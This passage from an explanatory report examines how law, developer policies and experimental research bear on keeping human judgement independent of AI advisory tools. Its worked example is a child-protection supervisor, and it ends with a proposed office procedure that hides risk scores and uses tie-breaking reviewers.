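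The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that reading for credit scores in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and cited trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

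The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court was also concerned that if only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either company, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA officially hadn't made a decision.

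The judgement concerned contracts, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to child protection. If it did, Article 22 could apply to the supervisor's tool in an office that nearly always follows the score, but not in one that gives the file and the colleague as much attention as the score.

Those habits are hard to prove, because an AI adviser can influence two offices to very different degrees even if they override it equally often. The Court also did not say how often a lender must reject scores before it no longer counts as drawing strongly on them.

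### Where American laws draw the line

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or recommends people for jobs and promotions. Employers must have an independent auditor check it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. These duties apply only if the software substantially assists or replaces discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

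An employer can therefore avoid the law by saying that managers treat the score as one factor among several. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it didn't apply to them. City officials have not enforced the law very strictly. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

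Colorado's legislature set a much lower bar in its 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205. A system was high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in an important decision about someone's job, loan, housing or similar matter. It met that test if its output merely assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law to 30 June 2026 to leave time for changes, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of such a test than as a guide to organisations' current duties.

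California's privacy regulator took a third approach in rules finalised in 2025, which businesses must comply with from January 2027. The rules cover technology that businesses use to make significant decisions without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A system whose advice can be ignored therefore falls outside the rules only if someone meets all three conditions.

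None of these laws deals with child-protection screening, but the supervisor's case shows how much their tests differ. Suppose she estimates a 40 percent chance of serious harm from the file, the colleague's estimate is also 40 percent, and the AI's is 80. She gives her own estimate a weight of 0.4 and each adviser's a weight of 0.3. Her combined estimate is then 0.4 × 40 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.3 × 80, or 52 percent, and she investigates because her threshold is 50. Without the AI, her estimate would have been 40 percent and she would have closed the case.

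The AI counts under Colorado's 2024 test because it could alter the outcome, and in this case it did. It probably doesn't count under New York's, because she gave the file more weight. A lawyer for the family could argue that the AI overruled what the file and the colleague both suggested. The county would answer that she never reached a separate conclusion for it to overrule. That answer is strongest if she didn't write down an opinion before seeing the score, so the New York test gives organisations a reason not to record one.

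The table applies each test to two supervisors, on the assumption that the law in question covered child protection.

| Test | What brings an advisory system under the rules | She weighs the file, the colleague and the AI | She almost always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6 | A listed purpose, with no exception for profiling | Covered | Covered |
| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | The decision maker draws strongly on the score | Uncertain | Probably covered |
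| New York City | The output is the only or heaviest factor, or overrules others | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Colorado (2024 text) | The output assists and could alter the outcome | Covered | Covered |
| California | No qualified person analyses the case | Not covered | Covered, unless she still analyses each case |

The tests mostly give the same result for a supervisor who defers to the AI, but different results for a careful one. Rules that depend on how she works can spare an organisation that uses a tool responsibly, but they also reward one that only claims to. A test based on purpose or possible effect seems better for deciding which tools must be evaluated before use, because applying it doesn't require knowing how the supervisor thinks.

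### What AI developers require

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models also set conditions, which they revise often. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, credit, medical care, law enforcement and essential government services. They also prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

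Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires that, in fields such as law, healthcare, insurance and finance, a professional qualified in the field review the advice or decision before it becomes final. Users must also disclose that AI helped produce it. The company says these requirements apply when the output reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses.

Google's December 2024 policy prohibits automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm people's rights in high-risk fields, including social welfare. "Supervision" is a looser word than "review", since a person could supervise a system without looking at each case.

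None of these versions requires reviewers to get independent human advice, or customers to show that reviewers ever reject an output. Under these policies, an official who approved a thousand recommendations in a row would count as having reviewed them all. Only Anthropic's policy requires the reviewer to be qualified in every case it covers, and even a qualified reviewer may not have enough time.

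These policies wouldn't apply to a statistical tool like Allegheny County's, which doesn't run on any of the three companies' models. They could apply to the colleague who pastes his notes into a chatbot and passes on its recommendation as his own. Arguably, a human has reviewed that recommendation twice, because he has read it and the supervisor makes the decision, but she doesn't know it came from an AI.

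A company that builds a product on someone else's model may also struggle to give reviewers the information they need. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance staff to study the case of a hiring tool. The tool reads CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist, and recruiters make the final choice. Under the AI Act, the company that builds the tool is responsible for making it comply. But the developer of the underlying model may not disclose enough for the company to explain the tool's limits to recruiters, which would make it hard for them to oversee the tool.

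### Human judgement over the use of force

The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to Military Times. The directive does not require a person to approve every target, and it sets no minimum time for a decision.

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and software that recommends a target to an officer is not necessarily part of a weapon. If the officer then orders an ordinary missile strike, the recommendation may have shaped the decision without being subject to the directive's standard. Witnesses before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission were worried about this kind of influence in September 2026.

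The commission opened that hearing with an example of human judgement from Iraq. In 2004 an Army squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He made eye contact with one, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An officer who approves a target on a screen may have as much authority as Ellison but can't see anyone's face.

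The department also wants faster decisions. Its 2023 AI strategy called for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it, and its 2026 strategy calls for redesigning military work around AI. The level of judgement considered appropriate could easily shrink as the expected speed rises, even if the directive doesn't change.

Anna Mysyshyn, the Ukrainian researcher who testified about the approval button, wanted the military to test whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure. Steve Feldstein, another witness, proposed checking after strikes whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. The military would learn more about human control from either check than from the directive's wording, but the department may find the second difficult. In May 2026, the department's inspector general reported that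 the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and that funding for its data platform had ended.

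## Which designs keep the choice to ignore the AI real?

Laws that protect the right to disregard an AI adviser mostly leave each office to work out how its staff can use that right. The best design depends on what is going wrong. If the supervisor sees the score of 17 before she opens the boy's file, she may never form her own view. If she does have a view, she may not know whether the score is a good reason to change it. Or she may be sure the score is wrong but follow it anyway because her manager counts overrides. Hiding the score until she has read the file could help her form her own view first, but it wouldn't relieve the pressure she feels from her manager's count.

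### Judging the case before seeing the score

The simplest change is to make the decision maker record her own answer before the software shows her the AI's. The supervisor would read the boy's file and choose "investigate" or "close" before seeing the 17, and she could still change her answer afterward.

Noti and Chen's *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2023) reports that people predicted defendants' risk most accurately with this order in a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen. Buçinca and colleagues ran a later, often-cited test in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

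When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64 percent of the time if they saw it at once, compared with 48 percent across the three slower arrangements. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three, so their experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a half-minute wait. Accuracy over all the questions hardly changed, at 57 percent compared with 56.

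Bad advice still made people much less accurate. On the questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people in the slower arrangements and 8 percent for people who saw the suggestion at once. The participants who liked their system most also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an office shouldn't choose a design by asking which one its staff prefer.

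Experts are also affected by whether they see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Radiologists who saw the AI's opinion from the start reported 71 percent of the findings it flagged, compared with 65 percent for those who judged first. On findings where experts usually agree, those who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 percent compared with 62) and less accurate when it was right (94 compared with 96). These figures are rough because there were so few participants. The order made little difference to findings that needed immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists already looked hard for those.

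The radiologists who judged first made little use of the AI. They revised only about 5 percent of the answers it contradicted, although it was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they and the AI disagreed. But judging first took no extra time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

Judging first seems to reduce over-reliance partly by making people use less advice of any kind. Committing to an answer may make it harder to give up, especially for someone who feels sure of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people whose first answers differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 percent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after accounting for whether the person and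 the AI were right. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were also reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were correct.

An office that wants this design also has to hide the score everywhere, not just on the decision screen. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who could see in their worklist whether the AI had classified an examination as normal. Some read all the "normal" examinations consecutively with the AI-supported software, then switched to another program for the rest. Similarly, a supervisor whose queue is sorted from highest score to lowest will know roughly how the AI scored the boy before she opens his file.

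### Keeping the two judgements apart

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called a hybrid confirmation tree, in which nobody has to weigh the AI's advice. In the boy's case, the supervisor reads the file without any AI output and decides to close it. The software separately recommends an investigation. Because the two disagree, a second supervisor reads the file, also without the AI's output, and makes the final decision. If the first supervisor had also chosen to investigate, that decision would have been final.

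Under this design, a supervisor can no longer override the AI alone, but the AI's recommendation takes effect only if somebody reached the same answer without seeing it. Nobody has to remember to ask for a second opinion, which matters because most people who could request one never did.

To test the tree, Berger and colleagues used 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The researchers paired people's recorded unaided answers to work out what the tree would have decided, then compared those decisions with the ones people made after receiving the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a tie-breaker in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

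The difference arises when a person and the AI disagree. When the AI was right, people who received its advice adopted it 34 percent of the time, while tie-breakers sided with it 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received its advice rejected it 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for tie-breakers. The AI was right in 77 percent of all cases, so the tree gained more correct answers than it lost.

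The loss is still serious because it falls on the cases that human oversight is supposed to catch. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with AI advice. But the tree found more of the true positives, such as real cancers, in every dataset, which is somewhat reassuring for an office that mainly fears missing children in danger.

Two formulas show how this works. Let h be a person's accuracy and a the AI's. The tree's accuracy is:

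h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with her, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it.

For a person who receives AI advice, let k be the share of wrong opposing advice she rejects and s the share of right opposing advice she adopts. Her accuracy is:

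h × a + h × (1 − a) × k + (1 − h) × a × s

Suppose people are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent. The tree then gives the same result as a majority vote among the supervisor, the AI and a colleague. It is right in 82.6 percent of cases (0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168) and needs a second person in 38 percent. With the measured values of 0.80 for k and 0.34 for s, the advised person is right in 75.4 percent of cases (0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082).

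The 82.6 percent figure depends on the assumption that the people's errors are unrelated to the AI's. In fact, tie-breakers were right 47 percent of the time when the AI was wrong and 71 percent of the time when it was right, probably because some cases are hard for everyone. With those two rates in the formula, the tree's accuracy falls to 79.6 percent, which is still about four points better than the advised person but no better than the AI alone. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about photographs of the eye, that a further reader can correct an AI's mistake only if the human readers don't share it. A tie-breaker who quietly asks a chatbot would weaken the tree further.

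Accuracy alone therefore does not always favor the tree over the AI. The case for the tree depends on wanting a person who has read the file to be responsible for the decision.

The tree's advantage over AI advice depends heavily on the tie-breaker's accuracy. In the five datasets where the same people had judged cases with and without AI advice, Berger and colleagues sorted the people by unaided accuracy. With a tie-breaker from the top third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for the weakest people and 5.6 points for the strongest. With one from the bottom third, it did slightly worse than AI advice for everyone. An office should therefore have its best supervisor settle disputed cases.

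Explanations did not generally close the gap. When the AI also explained its advice, the tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People working unaided were right 51 percent of the time on that task, so a human tie-breaker was little better than chance.

In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in four medical tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses. "Separate judges" refers to the same procedure as the tree.

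| Task | Person alone | AI alone | AI shown at once | Judgement first | Separate judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76 | 80 | 84 | 77 | 87 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 54 | 70 | 82 | 66 | 63 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | not tested | 88 | 89 |
| Endoscopy videos | 77 | 82 | not tested | 80 | 85 |

Cabitza and colleagues compared people who judged first with people who saw the AI's answer at once on two tasks, and those who judged first did much worse on both. Separate judges did best on the other three tasks but badly on the heart tracings, where the participants alone were right only 54 percent of the time. An office should find out how accurate its staff are without the AI before it chooses a design.

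The results for separate judges come from a simulation that paired recorded first answers, as in Berger and colleagues' analysis. The tree formula also predicts 87 percent on the MRI scans, as though people's errors were unrelated to the AI's. That may be because the AI on this task was simulated too, so its mistakes need not have fallen on the scans that people found hard.

Cabitza and colleagues also count the human judgements each design requires. For 1,000 cases, showing the AI's answer at once requires 1,000 judgements. Having the person judge first requires 2,000, although the second look may be brief. Using separate judges requires 1,380 if the first person and the AI disagree in 38 percent of cases.

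Hospitals have tried a related design on real patients. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which an AI replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. It found as many cancers with half as many independent human readings, but 38 percent more cases went to arbitration. The design saved labour because each mammogram already had two human readers. In a child-protection office where one supervisor decides alone, it would add arbitration without saving labour.

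### Advising only where it helps

Another approach is for the AI to give advice only when it is likely to improve the decision. Noti and Chen noticed that advice often came when people didn't need it. In data from the 2019 experiment, people's first predictions were more accurate than the algorithm's 36 percent of the time, and in about a third of those cases people made their predictions worse after seeing the algorithm's.

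Noti and Chen trained a second model to predict when the algorithm would be more accurate than the person, using the defendant's details and the person's own first estimate. They asked 1,096 online workers to estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release. Workers who received advice selectively, based on the second model's predictions, saw the algorithm's estimate in 37 percent of cases. Their final estimates were more accurate than those of workers who made their own estimate first and then always saw the algorithm's. Giving advice at random times did not produce this improvement.

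Selective advice may also keep people's own judgement more independent. The algorithm never predicted zero risk. People working without it predicted zero 10.5 percent of the time, and those predictions were more accurate than their average. People who always saw the algorithm's estimate almost stopped predicting zero, even in the first estimates they made before seeing it. People given selective advice still predicted zero 11 percent of the time. A supervisor who judges every case first but sees the score straight afterwards may therefore gradually shift their first judgements towards the tool's scores.

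But people followed selective advice much more closely, moving 81 percent of the way to the algorithm's estimate on average, compared with 32 percent for people who always saw it. Noti and Chen suspect that people get used to constant advice and value rare advice more. With selective advice, the supervisor would decide most cases without the AI's influence but would be less likely to question its advice when it did appear.

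Selective advice also led to fewer false alarms but more missed risks. People who received it wrongly rated 23 percent of harmless defendants as high-risk, compared with 38 percent for people who always saw the estimate. But they missed 51 percent of the defendants who went on to break the terms, compared with 42 percent. If 30 of every 100 defendants would break the terms, selective advice would prevent about 11 false alarms and miss about three more real risks. An office that considers a missed danger four times as bad as a needless visit would therefore gain nothing from selective advice.

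An AI that sometimes gives no advice can also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input seemed useful, and twice saw the message "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

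Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills most highly, those who had seen the AI abstain accepted its later advice 53 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those who always got advice. For everyone else, the rates were 68 percent with abstention and 73 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tires confident people because they have to keep comparing it with their own opinion.

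Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Where one group saw the AI abstain, the other got advice to pick a particular good option even if they had already chosen an equally good one, which could easily annoy someone who knows the subject. The advice was always sound and the software withheld it at random, so the experiment shows how people react to an AI that sometimes abstains, not whether abstaining improves decisions. If experienced supervisors respond like the confident participants, they might accept more advice from a selective tool, whether the advice is right or wrong.

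A supervisor could also take missing advice as a sign that nothing is wrong, as Skitka's students seemed to do when their computer aid gave no prompt. The screen should make clear that "no advice" doesn't mean "low risk".

### What the organisation has to do

Controlling when the supervisor sees the score doesn't give her time to read the file or protect her from her manager. The table lists organisational measures and separates evidence from recommendations.

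| Measure | Failure it addresses | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for agreeing as well as overriding | Disagreeing takes more work than agreeing | Indirect test: Beck and colleagues' participants rejected fewer figures when that meant extra typing | A sentence or two per case |
| Planted wrong cases | Nobody knows how many errors staff catch | Tested as a way to measure over-reliance; a proposal as a routine safeguard | Staff time, and care to protect real families |
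| Sampled review of agreements | Acceptance without checking looks like agreement | Recommendation: European data protection staff suggest auditing agreement rates | Repeat readings of some files |
| No career penalty for overrides | Staff follow advice they believe is wrong | Recommendation from the same body; workers in Allegheny County described the problem | Managers give up an easy measure of performance |
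| Protected time | Staff cannot look for errors | Partly tested: time pressure increased pathologists' reliance on AI, but not the frequency of automation bias | Staff hours |

*Stuck on Suggestions* found that pathologists under time pressure moved further towards the AI's answer, which could make mistakes worse even if it didn't make them more common. Giving staff more time therefore doesn't guarantee that they will avoid automation bias, but they still need enough time to read the file.

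The override rate is a poor measure of the AI's influence, but an office whose staff judge each case before seeing the AI's advice can also log their first answers. The two offices each overrode the AI in 130 of 1,000 cases, but such logs would show that staff switched to the AI's answer in 35 percent of their initial disagreements in one office and 74 percent in the other. The log would still understate the AI's influence if staff had learned to imitate the tool, and it would be useless if they typed their first answers without reading the file.

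The log should also record the supervisor's reasons. When her first answer differs from the AI's, she should have to write a sentence explaining why she kept or changed her answer, so that neither choice lets her avoid the work.

Planting errors can test whether the staff would notice a badly wrong score, which even this log can't show. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains how Dratsch and colleagues did this with radiologists. They made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, then introduced wrong ones. An office could do something similar with files from closed cases, but it should never leave a false score on a live referral, where a supervisor might act on it.

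A few planted cases give only a rough estimate of how often one person catches the tool's errors. If a supervisor catches 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. If the whole office catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 percent. The results are therefore much more useful for judging the office than for ranking its staff. Sharing them could also help staff learn how often the tool fails and what its failures look like. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system among the possible remedies for automation bias.

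Reviewing decisions that agreed with the AI shows what happens in real cases. Suppose an office has 870 such decisions a year and rereads 5 percent of them, or 44 files. If 3 percent of the decisions contain a mistake that a careful reader would notice, the review has a 74 percent chance of finding at least one. The reviewer should decide each case without seeing the score or the original decision, because otherwise she may just accept both.

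### A procedure for the supervisor's office

Suppose the boy's county has 1,000 referrals a year and now spends two minutes on each, or 33 hours in all. Suppose also that a proper reading takes 15 minutes. The following procedure combines the best-supported measures.

1. Staff send an investigator at once if the law requires it or a child seems to be in immediate danger. These cases skip the remaining steps.
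2. The software sorts the other referrals by the type of allegation and hides the score from everyone. The colleague who took the call writes down the facts, where he got each one, and his recommendation. This takes him a few minutes per call.
3. The supervisor reads the file and records her decision with a sentence of reasons. For 1,000 referrals, this takes 250 hours a year.
4. The software compares her decision with the AI's recommendation. If they match, the decision stands. If they differ, the office's most accurate supervisor reads the file without seeing either answer, makes the decision and answers for it. At a disagreement rate of 38 percent, this takes another 95 hours.
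5. The same senior supervisor also rereads 5 percent of the cases where the first supervisor and the AI agreed. The office mixes these with the disputed cases so that she can't tell which are which. This takes about eight hours.
6. Staff judge 40 closed cases a year with the score visible, some of them with a planted error. This takes ten hours. Managers see the results of steps 4 to 6 for the whole office, without names.

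In the boy's case, the first supervisor decides to close the file because of the aunt's meals, but the AI recommends an investigation. The senior supervisor phones the school, confirms that the aunt is helping, and closes the case. Because the senior supervisor shares responsibility for going against a score of 17, the first supervisor has less reason to follow the score just to avoid blame.

Hiding the AI's score can also keep relevant information from the supervisors. If the score is high because of a hospital record that they can't normally see, neither supervisor can take that record into account. Where the law allows it, the office should add such records to the file and hide only the score.

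Some offices may want to let any supervisor's decision to investigate stand, without a tie-break, because missing a child in danger is worse than a needless visit. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 children are in serious danger, and supervisors are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, whether or not a child is in danger. Compared with a tie-break, this rule would find about four more children in danger and cause about 150 more needless visits. It would find about seven more, instead of four, if tie-breakers shared the AI's mistakes as often as they did in Berger and colleagues' data. In either case, a county should adopt the rule if it considers missing a child 40 times as bad as a needless visit, but not if it considers it only four times as bad.

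Excluding the colleague's notes, the procedure takes about 363 hours a year, 330 more than the county uses now. The increase is roughly eight weeks of one person's work, and two-thirds of it is the time needed to read each file properly. The county should first try the procedure on closed cases, because a tie-break is of little use if its supervisors are barely better than chance. If it can't spare all the hours, it should cut the tie-breaks before the reading time, since a supervisor who hasn't read the file has no judgement of her own to compare with the score.
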